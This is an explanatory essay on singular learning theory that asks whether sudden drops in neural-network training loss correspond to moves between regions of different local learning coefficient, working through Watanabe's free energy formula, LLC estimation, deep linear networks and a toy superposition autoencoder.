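# Do sudden changes in neural-network training mark moves between regions of different effective complexity?

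## The claim, and how effective complexity is measured

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of them, in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the data. The loss tends to fall smoothly over a long run, but it can also stay on a plateau for a long time and then drop. In another exception, called grokking, a network that has fitted its training examples but fails on all others starts to get new examples right much later in training.

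Singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators, suggests an explanation for these abrupt changes. Points in parameter space differ in how freely the parameters can vary without changing the loss. This freedom is called degeneracy, and more of it means lower effective complexity. A sudden change in training would then mark a move between regions of parameter space with different effective complexity.

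*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) describes one such change in a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. The network compresses six input features into two hidden numbers, so each feature can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. In a typical run, the loss stays near 0.104 while four of the arrows form a square and the other two have shrunk to nothing. The loss then drops to about 0.069, and the arrows form a regular pentagon. The researchers' estimate of the network's effective complexity jumps at the same time, although the data and the training procedure stay the same.

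On a weak reading, the claim is only that complexity changes when behaviour changes. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a claim of this kind about transformers, the type of network behind language models. They found that changes in degeneracy "coincide" with changes in internal structure and behaviour, and they call this suggestive evidence of a link. The weak claim could be true for an uninteresting reason, since many quantities computed from a network's parameters might change when the network reorganises.

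On a strong reading, the difference in complexity explains the change, in that the network ended up in the new region because of that region's tradeoff between complexity and loss. Chen and colleagues propose a version called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that every such jump in training has a matching jump in what a Bayesian statistician would conclude as the amount of data grows. The hypothesis is falsifiable because the theory allows a matching jump only for certain combinations of loss and complexity. It also assumes that this account of Bayesian inference carries over to SGD, which nobody has proved.

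In a rival account, features may grow gradually inside the network while only the visible result changes suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, makes the general point that a sharp transition in test loss or accuracy does not imply an abrupt change in any single component.

### Three meanings of "phase transition", two of "basin"

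Nearly everyone in this literature says "phase transition", and they mean three different things by it.

In most deep-learning papers, a sudden change means a steep stretch in a curve plotted against training steps. How steep the curve looks depends partly on how many steps the plot covers. A change that takes ten thousand steps looks gradual on a plot of the first twenty thousand and abrupt on a plot of a million. Chen and colleagues define a more precise concept, the dynamical transition. A training run makes one when it is near one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) and later near another, without coming near any others in between.

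A Bayesian phase transition happens as the amount of data increases, not over the steps of a training run. Bayesian inference updates a prior distribution over parameters on data to get a posterior distribution. For models like neural networks, the posterior can be concentrated almost entirely in one region of parameter space and then, once the number of samples passes a critical value, almost entirely in another.

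Physicists use the term "phase transition" for a point where a system's free energy, or one of its derivatives, stops being smooth, as when water boils. Strictly speaking, this happens only in an infinite system. With a finite number of molecules, the free energy is a smooth function of temperature, and what looks like a jump is a very steep slope that gets steeper as the system grows. So anyone who claims such a transition in a neural network has to name a measure of size that can grow without limit, such as the network's width, and show that the change sharpens as that size increases.

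Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. Smooth equations can produce a steep loss curve, and the Bayesian posterior can switch between two regions even if SGD never moves between them.

"Basin" has a similar problem. In the strict sense, a basin is the set of parameters from which descent leads to one particular minimum. A network taking very small downhill steps cannot leave such a basin without noise or a large step. In the loose sense, a basin is any region around a critical point. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses the loose sense when it describes grokking as a transition from a memorising basin to a generalising one, since the theory it applies requires only a neighbourhood around each solution, not a barrier between them. The distinction matters for timing, because crossing a barrier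 depends on chance, while a network can leave a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but the loss still falls in some directions, just by training for long enough. "Region" is the safer word because it doesn't imply a barrier.

### Counting near-optimal parameters

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predictions change when the parameters change slightly, is invertible everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular.

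A neural network can often compute the same function with different parameters. For example, the common ReLU activation passes positive inputs through and blocks negative ones, so doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling is possible nearly everywhere in parameter space, so it does little to distinguish one solution from another. Changes that preserve the function only in some places are more informative. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. The parameters of a network that uses few of its neurons can therefore vary in more ways without changing the output than those of a network that uses them all.

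The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) puts a number on this room. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by measuring volume. Start at a local minimum w\* of the population loss, the average loss over the whole distribution from which the data come. Choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, and in the simplest case it follows a power law:

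V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (In general, the formula also includes a power of −log ε, which depends on a whole number m called the multiplicity.) When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many near-optimal parameters remain even at a strict tolerance.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The parameters with loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and the valley is more degenerate. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for w² shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, a factor of ten, while the interval for w⁴ shrinks from about 0.63 to 0.2, a factor of only about three.

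In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum looks like a sum of d squares. The near-optimal set is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on SLT, gives an example with ten parameters in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss is a sum of ten squares, λ is 10/2. If only eight of the parameters appear in the loss, two directions are free and λ is 8/2. For this reason Cullen and colleagues treat 2λ as an effective dimension, a count of the parameters in use. When the loss has quartic or more degenerate valleys, 2λ need not be a whole number.

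Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter when you halve an already small error.

Hoogland and colleagues point out that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss usually used to measure how flat a minimum is, cannot distinguish a direction in which the loss grows like w⁴ from one in which it doesn't grow at all, because both second derivatives are zero at the minimum. Rescaling the parameters also changes measures of curvature, even if the network still computes the same function. It doesn't change the LLC, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches volumes by bounded factors, which doesn't change the exponent.

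λ can also change while the loss stays put. Lau and colleagues use the two-parameter loss w₁²·w₂⁴ as an example, with λ = 1/4 at the origin. The loss is zero along both axes, which form a cross. At a point on the w₂ axis away from the origin, the loss grows as a square when you step off the axis, so λ = 1/2. On the w₁ axis it grows as a fourth power, so λ = 1/4. A network could slide along one arm of the cross and out along the other, and halve its λ without its loss ever leaving zero. There is no barrier anywhere on the way.

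The LLC measures complexity for a given architecture on given data, not how complicated the network's behaviour would look to a person. Lau and colleagues show this with a contrived model in which a single parameter w between 0 and 1 mixes two functions, with weight w⁸ on a trivial one (output equals input) and 1 − w⁸ on a random lookup table. λ is 1/2 if the true function is the trivial one and 1/16 if it is the lookup table. For this model the random table is far simpler, in the sense that much less information is needed to pin the parameter down. It would therefore be circular to say that networks favour simple functions because they favour low λ, a point Lau and colleagues credit to Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory. They suspect that λ matches ordinary simplicity better in real networks than in their example, but they leave that for later work.

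### Watanabe's free energy formula

How does a Bayesian weigh a region that fits the data well against one that is less complex? By adding up the posterior weight in each. The local free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of that weight, so the region with the lowest F holds the most posterior mass. Watanabe's formula gives its size for a large number of samples n:

F ≈ nL + λ log n + lower-order terms

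L is the loss at the best point in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The lower-order terms include a log log n term, which involves the multiplicity, and a constant that depends partly on the region's weight under the prior.

The λ log n term comes from the volume law. Each parameter's weight contains a factor exp(−n × loss), so a parameter whose loss exceeds the region's lowest loss, L, by much more than 1/n adds little to the region's total weight. That total is roughly exp(−nL) times the volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of L, and this volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the total is therefore roughly nL + λ log n. This is only a sketch; the full proof needs advanced algebraic geometry and technical conditions, one of which, Lau and colleagues acknowledge, may or may not hold for real data.

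Now set two regions against each other. Region A has loss 0.50 and λ = 10. Region B fits better, with loss 0.45, but is more complex, with λ = 25. Ignoring the lower-order terms:

| Samples n | F of region A | F of region B | Where the posterior sits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 569.1 | 622.7 | A |
| 2,325 | 1,240.0 | 1,240.0 | evenly split |
| 5,000 | 2,585.2 | 2,462.9 | B |

B gains 0.05 per sample from its better fit and pays 15 log n for its extra complexity. The two balance when n / log n = 15 / 0.05 = 300, which gives a critical sample size of about 2,325. (The equation has another solution just above n = 1, where a formula for large n means nothing.)

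The switch is fast because the odds between the regions are the exponential of the difference in their free energies, F. A hundred samples before the crossing, the odds favour A by nearly 80 to 1, and a hundred samples after it they favour B by about the same margin. The odds change smoothly throughout, so there is no singularity in the physicist's sense.

The neglected constants can move the crossing. If B's constant were 5 higher than A's, the switch would happen at about 2,440 samples. For the autoencoder's change from square to pentagon, Chen and colleagues predict a critical sample size of about 327 without the constants and about 380 with their estimate of them, which is a tolerable difference. At very small n, the constants can determine whether there is a crossing at all, but the formula may describe the posterior badly there anyway because it holds for large n.

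### Two patterns

Write ΔL for the change in loss from the old region to the new one and Δλ for the change in λ. Without constants, a crossing requires

n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL

For any n above 1 the left side is positive, so if the new region has lower loss, the two curves can cross only if it also has higher λ. In this first pattern, loss falls while complexity rises. As the amount of data grows, the Bayesian posterior shifts from the simpler, less accurate region to the more complex, more accurate one. The autoencoder's move from square to pentagon follows this pattern. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, extend this idea to training and propose that the trade-off between loss and complexity shifts during the run. This is an analogy with the Bayesian case, because the dataset doesn't grow in an ordinary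 training run and the formula contains no step count.

If loss, λ and the constant all fall, the new region has lower free energy at every sample size, so there is no Bayesian transition. A training run that jumped between two such regions would be a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' antecedent hypothesis.

The other pattern appears when two regions fit equally well. The nL terms cancel, and the difference in free energy is (λ_A − λ_B) log n. The posterior favours the region with the lower λ, increasingly so as n grows. *Patterning* (2026) relies on this principle to determine which of several algorithms with equal loss the posterior favours. Cullen and colleagues apply it to grokking, where a memorising solution and a generalising one both have nearly zero training loss. SLT gives a reason to expect the low-λ solution to generalise, because the Bayesian generalisation error exceeds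 its minimum by about λ/n, as Murfet explains to Filan. With 2,325 samples, this excess is about 0.011 for λ = 25 and 0.004 for λ = 10. The result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, which nobody computes for a large network, and does not directly cover a single network trained by SGD.

When the losses are equal, the leading terms give no critical sample size, because log n is positive for every n above 1 and the region with lower λ is therefore favored from the start. Cullen and colleagues write that the competition can produce a sharp switch at a critical sample size, but with equal losses that switch has to come from the lower-order terms. Suppose λ falls from 25 to 10 and the new region's constant is 60 higher, perhaps because the prior gave it very little weight. The curves then cross where log n = 4, at about 55 samples, and this crossing point depends on the prior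 as much as on complexity. A small difference in loss can also produce a switch, but in the wrong direction. If the simpler region's loss is 0.001 higher and we ignore the constants, it is favored until roughly 180,000 samples, after which the region with higher λ is favored.

So when the losses are equal, the formula ranks the two regions but doesn't predict when the network will move between them. Cullen and colleagues accept this. They separate which region is statistically favoured from when SGD reaches it, and they attribute the timing to the dynamics of optimisation. This reading of the theory seems right to me, but only if we accept that complexity could explain why a network ends up generalising, while the suddenness, which made grokking famous, would need another explanation.

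A memorising network matches a generalising one on the training examples but does far worse on fresh ones, so the two have equal loss only on the training set. Cullen and colleagues deal with this by studying the loss landscape of the fixed training set. That is reasonable, but it differs from the setting of the theorems, where n grows and a network that had memorised the old samples would start to fail on the new ones.

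### Estimating λ from a checkpoint

Nobody can work out λ by hand for a real network, except in a few special families. Lau and colleagues give a way to estimate it, and almost every measurement in this field uses their method or a variant. The method needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's parameters at some moment in training, and works as follows.

1. Start a random walk at the checkpoint w\*. Each step has a downhill part, computed from a random batch of data as in SGD, and a dose of random noise. This is Langevin sampling. The downhill part is weakened by a factor β = 1/log n, which lets the walk wander further than the ordinary posterior would.
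2. Add a pull back towards w\*, proportional to the distance from it. Its strength is a setting called γ. Without it the walk could drift off and measure some other region.
3. Throw away the early steps. Average the loss over the rest, and subtract the loss at w\*.
4. Multiply this average excess loss by n/log n. The result is the estimated LLC.

If there are many near-optimal parameters around the checkpoint, the walk reaches them easily, the excess loss stays small, and the estimate is low. When volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ divided by n/log n, so multiplying it by n/log n gives λ. For example, if the loss is w² and n/log n is 1,000, the walk's positions settle into a bell curve in which w² averages 1/2,000, and multiplying by 1,000 gives 1/2, the correct λ. Each step of the walk takes about as much compute as a step of SGD.

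The method assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum, because λ is defined only there. In the middle of training, it usually isn't one. Suppose that in one direction the loss has no minimum near the checkpoint and slopes down at a rate of 0.001 per unit. With n/log n = 1,000 and γ = 1, the walk drifts downhill, and that direction alone lowers the estimate by 1. Raising γ to 100 reduces this error to 0.01, but the stronger pull also makes the estimate undercount directions in which the loss curves gently. A direction with loss 0.01w² should contribute 1/2. It contributes 0.48 when γ is 1 and only 0.08 when γ is 100. Changing γ therefore reduces one error and increases the other, and a real network has thousands of directions of each kind.

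The true λ is always positive, but an estimate can be negative, which means that the average loss along the walk was lower than the loss at the checkpoint. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at the most degenerate points of their autoencoder with their standard settings. They could remove them by adjusting the step size, and they report that the estimates ranked the critical points correctly even with the negative values.

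Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator throughout the training of their transformers, and they acknowledge that their checkpoints are not minima. They defend this use by citing earlier work in which the estimator behaved well on trained parameters and during training, and they report that their own estimates were stable once the pull was strong enough. That stability is only partly reassuring, because a strong pull also makes an estimate stable by keeping the walk near its starting point.

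The theory also has a gap, even at a true minimum. Replacing a sharply bounded neighbourhood with a soft pull towards the minimum gives a free energy of the same form, with its own coefficient in front of log n. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this coefficient equals λ under suitable conditions on γ. The support so far is empirical and comes mainly from deep linear networks, where estimates can be compared with exact values.

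For language models, there is nothing to compare the estimates with. Murfet tells Filan that the absolute values there are most likely wrong, and that he has more confidence in the changes. That is enough for the weak claim, which needs only a change at the right moment. It is not enough for the strong claim, because errors in the absolute values can shift its predictions. If every estimate of λ were 20 per cent too high, the predicted switch between regions A and B would move from 2,325 samples to about 2,870.

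## Deep linear networks: sudden steps from smooth equations

Deep linear networks are a good first test of the claim because researchers have exact formulas for both their training curves and their λ. Such a network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinear activation in between. The product of these matrices is itself a matrix, so the network can compute only what a single linear layer could. But the loss depends on products of weights from different layers, which makes training nonlinear, and the loss often falls in steps separated by long plateaus.

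### The exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two weight matrices. They split the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s is called its singular value (a term unrelated to singular models). In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

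Let a(t) be the strength with which the network represents a mode at time t. It is the product of the mode's weight into the hidden layer and its weight out of it. Training moves a from a small starting value a₀ towards s:

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here t counts passes through the training data and τ is one divided by the learning rate. The solution is a sigmoid, the same curve that describes a population growing towards a fixed limit:

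a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · e^(−2st/τ))

While a is small, it grows exponentially, but it starts so close to zero that the growth is invisible for a long time. The gradient for each layer's weight is proportional to the other layer's weight, so both weights change slowly when they are near zero.

The mode reaches half its final strength when the exponential term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

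t = τ/(2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

The ratio a/(s − a) grows by a factor of e every τ/(2s). As a rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value s, this ratio goes from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the rise takes τ/(2s) · ln 81, or about 2.2τ/s, regardless of the starting value a₀.

| Starting value a₀ | Strength s | Half strength reached at | 10 to 90 per cent rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1.33τ | 0.73τ |
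| 0.001 | 1 | 3.45τ | 2.20τ |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 2.49τ | 0.73τ |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 6.91τ | 2.20τ |

Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the wait before the rise but don't change the rise itself. It looks steeper on a plot of the whole run because the plot covers a longer time.

When a network learns both modes, its squared error starts near 3² + 1² = 10, falls to about 1 and then falls to 0. With a₀ = 0.001, there is barely a plateau between the two drops, because the strong mode reaches 90 per cent at 1.70τ and the weak one reaches 10 per cent at 2.35τ. With a₀ = 0.000001, those times are 2.85τ and 5.81τ, so the error stays near 1 for about 3τ.

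Depth makes the contrast much bigger. For three weight matrices, Saxe and colleagues' equation becomes τ · da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a), and a^(4/3) is far smaller than a when a is close to zero. A mode with s = 1 reaches half strength at about 9.1τ if a₀ = 0.001 and at about 99τ if a₀ = 0.000001. The rise takes about 2τ either way. In the second case the network makes almost no visible progress for 98 per cent of the time it needs, and then learns the mode nearly all at once, although the equation is smooth.

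These formulas assume a very small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and initial weights that keep the modes separate and the layers balanced. Saxe and colleagues compared the two-matrix formula with simulations that started from small random weights instead. Their networks learned 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features, from a starting value of 10⁻⁶. The formula approximated the simulated curves reasonably well, even for a nonlinear (tanh) network, though Saxe and colleagues warn that agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

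### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus occur near saddle points of the loss. If the network has fully learned some of the modes and its weights for all the others are exactly zero, the gradient is zero and the network is at a critical point. This point is a saddle if a mode is still missing and a hidden neuron is free to represent it, because the loss falls when both of the mode's weights move away from zero together. Saxe and colleagues cite an earlier result that these networks have no local minima other than global ones.

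A network on a plateau is near a saddle and moving away from it at an exponentially growing rate. It has no barrier to cross and would leave without any noise from SGD. A penalty on large weights changes this, and noise can then carry a linear network from a higher rank to a lower one. These plateaus are "basins" only in the loose sense of regions around a critical point, but each step is still a dynamical transition in Chen and colleagues' sense.

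In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) gave a more general account that doesn't need specially prepared initial weights. They measure a network's progress by the rank of the matrix it computes, which is the number of modes it represents. In their account, training from very small weights visits a saddle of rank 0, then one of rank 1, and so on, until the network fits the data. At each stage the network behaves like a much narrower one, with only as many hidden neurons as the current rank.

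They proved only the beginning of this. As the scale α of the initial weights shrinks to zero, the path of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps leaves the origin as it would in a network with one neuron per layer, and approaches a saddle of rank 1. With two or three weight matrices this happens with probability 1, but with more they could guarantee only a probability of at least one half. The later steps are a conjecture, supported by experiments. One obstacle to a proof is that the network might approach the rank-1 saddle along an unlucky direction from which it doesn't escape in the expected way. Random initial weights rule this out at the origin, but the weights aren't randomised again at the next saddle.

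Jacot and colleagues also derived how long the first escape takes. The time is proportional to −log α for two weight matrices and to α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 matrices. In a network with four matrices, making the initial weights ten times smaller makes the first plateau a hundred times longer.

Large initial weights remove the plateaus. Jacot and colleagues showed that wide networks with large enough initial weights start close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. In this lazy regime, the network's internal features hardly change, and the loss falls exponentially from the start. In one experiment, they trained networks to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries. In the lazy regime, the solutions had almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero for all of them. With small initial weights, the error on the missing entries approached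 zero. The same architecture can learn the same data with or without sudden steps, depending on the size of the initial weights, which doesn't appear in the leading terms of Watanabe's formula.

It is less clear how far this carries over to other networks, and applying the complete picture to networks used in practice is still an extrapolation. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data, and describes the full sequence of saddles as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the first escape in deep networks with the ReLU activation. Earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks had relied on cases where they are equivalent to linear ones, and the evidence for several plateaus in deep ReLU networks came from experiments. Later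 work includes *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) and a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Saxe and Latham. The title of the conference paper, which is cited in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), attributes "a simplicity bias across neural network architectures" to saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

### Complexity and rank

Does λ rise as the network climbs from rank to rank? In the simplest version of the calculation it does. Take a network with d inputs, d outputs and a hidden layer of exactly r neurons, all in use. Its two weight matrices contain 2dr parameters. You can multiply one matrix by any invertible r × r matrix and the other by the inverse without changing their product, which frees r² directions. The loss is quadratic in the remaining 2dr − r² directions, so

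λ = r(2d − r)/2

For d = 5, this gives 4.5 at rank 1, 8 at rank 2 and 12.5 at rank 5.

But a real network has a fixed number of hidden neurons, and at a low-rank saddle some of them are idle. λ also isn't defined at a saddle, because the volume V(ε) would include a downhill region that doesn't shrink to zero as ε does.

One remedy is to remove the idle neurons. The saddle then becomes a minimum of a smaller network, and the formula above applies. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) instead keeps all the neurons and replaces the correct outputs in the data with the network's own outputs. The current parameters then fit the data perfectly, so they are a global minimum and λ has a meaning.

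The two remedies give very different numbers. For the second, a formula that Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the exact λ of a deep linear network from its layer widths and its rank. If the hidden layer has width d, the formula adds 3(d − r)²/8 to the earlier expression, plus 1/8 when d − r is odd. If the width is at least 2d, it gives d²/2 at every rank. With d = 5 and two weight matrices, the values are:

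| Rank | Idle neurons removed | Hidden width 5 | Hidden width 10 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

So λ rises from 0 to 12.5, rises from 9.5 to 12.5, or stays the same, depending on how many idle neurons there are and whether we count them. This is a problem for the claim that each step in the loss is a step in λ.

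The smallest possible network, with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, shows how this can happen. Its weights are a and b. The relabelled loss is (ab)² before the network learns its only mode and (ab − s)² afterwards. The volume of near-optimal parameters is proportional to ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) before and to ε^(1/2) after. The volume is therefore larger before the step, but only by a logarithmic factor, which the multiplicity describes. λ is 1/2 before and after, even though the network learns the mode in a sudden step.

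### Testing the estimator against exact values

Aoyagi's formula also provides a way to check the sampling method for estimating λ. Furman and Lau pointed out that the original work on the method had compared estimates with exact values only in two-dimensional toy models, which left it unclear whether the method measured λ in large networks at all. Lau also led the original work, so the criticism and the reply come from largely the same people.

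They generated random linear networks at six sizes, from about a thousand parameters to about a hundred million, with between 54 and 100 networks at each size. The largest had up to 40 layers and widths up to 3,000. To make the networks more realistic, they changed the rank of each weight matrix to a random value with probability one half. They then ran the estimator at the parameters that generated the data, where the loss is at its minimum.

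The estimates followed the exact values closely across the whole range. Furman and Lau plot the relative errors at each size but give no average. The estimates remained accurate when the estimator started from parameters that SGD had found in 50,000 steps of training, which is closer to how people use the method. However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the global minima, while the estimator measures λ at one of them. Furman and Lau expect the two values to be close but don't know that they are.

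The accuracy of the estimates depended on choosing the number and size of the steps carefully. The random walk took 10,000 steps for the smaller networks and 50,000 for the larger ones, and the estimates used only the last 10 per cent of each walk. The step size had to be 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest. If the steps are too small or too few, the walk doesn't reach all the near-optimal parameters and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, and in some runs the walk diverged.

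Furman and Lau recommend choosing the step size using the acceptance probability, a diagnostic from an older sampling method. It falls when numerical errors grow, and they aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They and Lau and colleagues both advise increasing the step size when the average is below this range. This looks like a mistake, because by their own account larger steps cause more numerical error.

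Rescaling can also make λ hard to estimate. It leaves the true λ of a ReLU network unchanged, but it can make the loss landscape very steep in some directions and very flat in others. Furman and Lau varied the scaling constant between two layers over eight orders of magnitude and got a stable estimate, but they had to use that known constant to adjust the step size separately for each layer. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the right adjustment in advance, so the sampler would have to learn it.

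For nonlinear networks, there is much less evidence that the estimates are accurate. In a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau's estimates agreed almost exactly with those from a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. This is evidence that using random batches adds little error, but both samplers could be wrong about λ in the same way. Furman and Lau say that a real test will require new mathematics. When Lau and colleagues applied the method to an image-recognition network, they tuned the sampler once for each set of experiments and removed the occasional negative or divergent estimates by hand.

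Furman and Lau also tracked the estimated LLC during training. They trained linear networks with five inputs and five outputs from small weights on a target with five modes of different strengths, and relabelled the data at each checkpoint as described above. The estimate rose each time the loss fell. They note that the loss alone is enough to detect these steps.

It is hard to know how much of that increase is in λ itself. The walk had only 100 steps at each checkpoint, compared with at least 10,000 in the accuracy tests, and short walks give estimates that are too low. The error is probably worst near the low-rank saddles, where many weights are almost zero and the walk has to go a long way before the loss changes much. If all the hidden layers have width 10 or more, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 12.5 at every rank for any depth, so a rising estimate in such a network would have to come from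 the multiplicity or the sampler. The rise would still reflect a real change in the landscape.

### Growth rate or complexity?

Removing the idle neurons gives the complexity account its best chance, because λ then rises at every step while the loss falls. This is the pattern for which the free energy formula predicts a Bayesian switch. Suppose a network with d = 5 has learned one mode and the next has strength s. If the outputs contain random noise of variance 1, leaving that mode unlearned costs s²/2 of loss per sample. Learning it raises λ from 4.5 to 8. Ignoring the constants, the switch happens when n / log n = 3.5 / (s²/2), which we can compare with the time at which training reaches half strength:

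| Strength s | Bayesian switch | Half strength, a₀ = 0.001 | Half strength, a₀ = 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | about 1,250 samples | 13.2τ | 30.5τ |
| 0.1 | about 6,100 samples | 23.0τ | 57.6τ |

Both accounts put the stronger mode, the one with larger s, first. A stronger mode reduces the loss more, so it takes less data to justify the extra complexity. It also produces a larger gradient, so it grows faster. This shared dependence on s is enough to explain why the orders match, so the match alone doesn't show that training follows the Bayesian sequence because of the trade-off between loss and complexity.

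The two accounts differ on timing. In this example, making the initial weights smaller more than doubles the training time but doesn't change the sample size at which the Bayesian posterior switches solutions. With enough data, the posterior favours the solution with both modes from the outset, but training still stalls at the saddle. In a wide network with its idle neurons included, λ doesn't change, so the leading terms of the formula predict no switch at any sample size, but the loss still falls in steps.

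The growth equation gives the time of each step from s, a₀ and the learning rate alone, with no term for complexity. It also explains why the network passes through simple solutions on its way to complex ones, since the strong modes finish growing while the weak ones are still close to zero. So although a change in λ may accompany a step in deep linear networks, it isn't needed to explain the step's timing.

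## A toy autoencoder that learns polygons

The complexity account is more likely to hold in the toy autoencoder that Chen and colleagues studied, whose arrows move from a square to a pentagon. Unlike a deep linear network, this autoencoder is nonlinear. It has only 18 parameters, so they could calculate the exact λ at some of its plateaus and sample its Bayesian posterior, which nobody can do reliably for a large network.

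### Why the arrows form polygons

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, introduced the Toy Model of Superposition in 2022 to study how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In Chen and colleagues' version, with six features and two hidden dimensions, the arrow of feature i is a column Wᵢ of the weight matrix, and each feature also has a bias bᵢ. Exactly one feature is active in each example, with a strength μ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When feature j is active, the network's output for feature i is

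ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ)

The loss is the squared error, summed over the six features and averaged over the data.

The output should be μ for the active feature and 0 for the others. Two arrows at least 90 degrees apart have a dot product of zero or less, which ReLU turns into zero, so they don't interfere. Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with biases of zero, reproduce four features perfectly. A fifth arrow has to come within 90 degrees of another. A square therefore leaves out two of the six features. Each missing feature is active a sixth of the time and adds μ² to the loss when active. Since μ² averages 1/3, the total loss is 2/18, or about 0.111.

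The network can lower its loss by 1/144 if it gives a missing feature a bias of 1/12, the feature's average value over the data, and so outputs 1/12 for that feature every time. A square with one such bias has a loss of 0.104, which is the plateau before the pentagon in a typical run.

In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, so they interfere. Biases of −0.28 cancel most of the interference but also reduce the output for the active feature, and longer arrows (1.17 instead of 1) make up for that reduction. The loss is 0.069, mostly from the missing sixth feature. A hexagon represents all six features, each less accurately, and has a loss of 0.048.

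Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points of the loss. They catalogued 18 families but did not claim that the list is complete. They write 4+ for a square with one guess, 4++ for a square with two, and 5+ for a pentagon with a guess for its sixth feature. A minus sign marks a corner whose bias is so negative that its feature never produces an output, which adds another 1/18 to the loss.

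### λ by counting

At the hexagon and the two pentagons, the loss is quadratic in every direction that changes it, so λ is half the number of such directions. The network has 18 parameters (twelve weights and six biases), and rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves at most 17 such directions.

At the hexagon, all 17 count, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the missing feature's bias can be any negative number and its arrow can be any short vector, because the feature still produces no output. This leaves three more parameters free (two weights and a bias), so λ = 14/2 = 7. At the 5+ pentagon, the sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow must be zero, so λ is again 8.5.

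| Critical point | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| 5+ | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

Chen and colleagues made the estimates from 10,000-step random walks, choosing the step size by hand for each group of critical points. The estimates are 6 to 17 per cent too high, and the one for 5+ is higher than the one for the hexagon, although the true values are equal. Chen and colleagues discarded every walk that spent more than 5 per cent of its time below the starting loss. This is sensible because such a walk has left the region, but it removes low estimates and keeps high ones.

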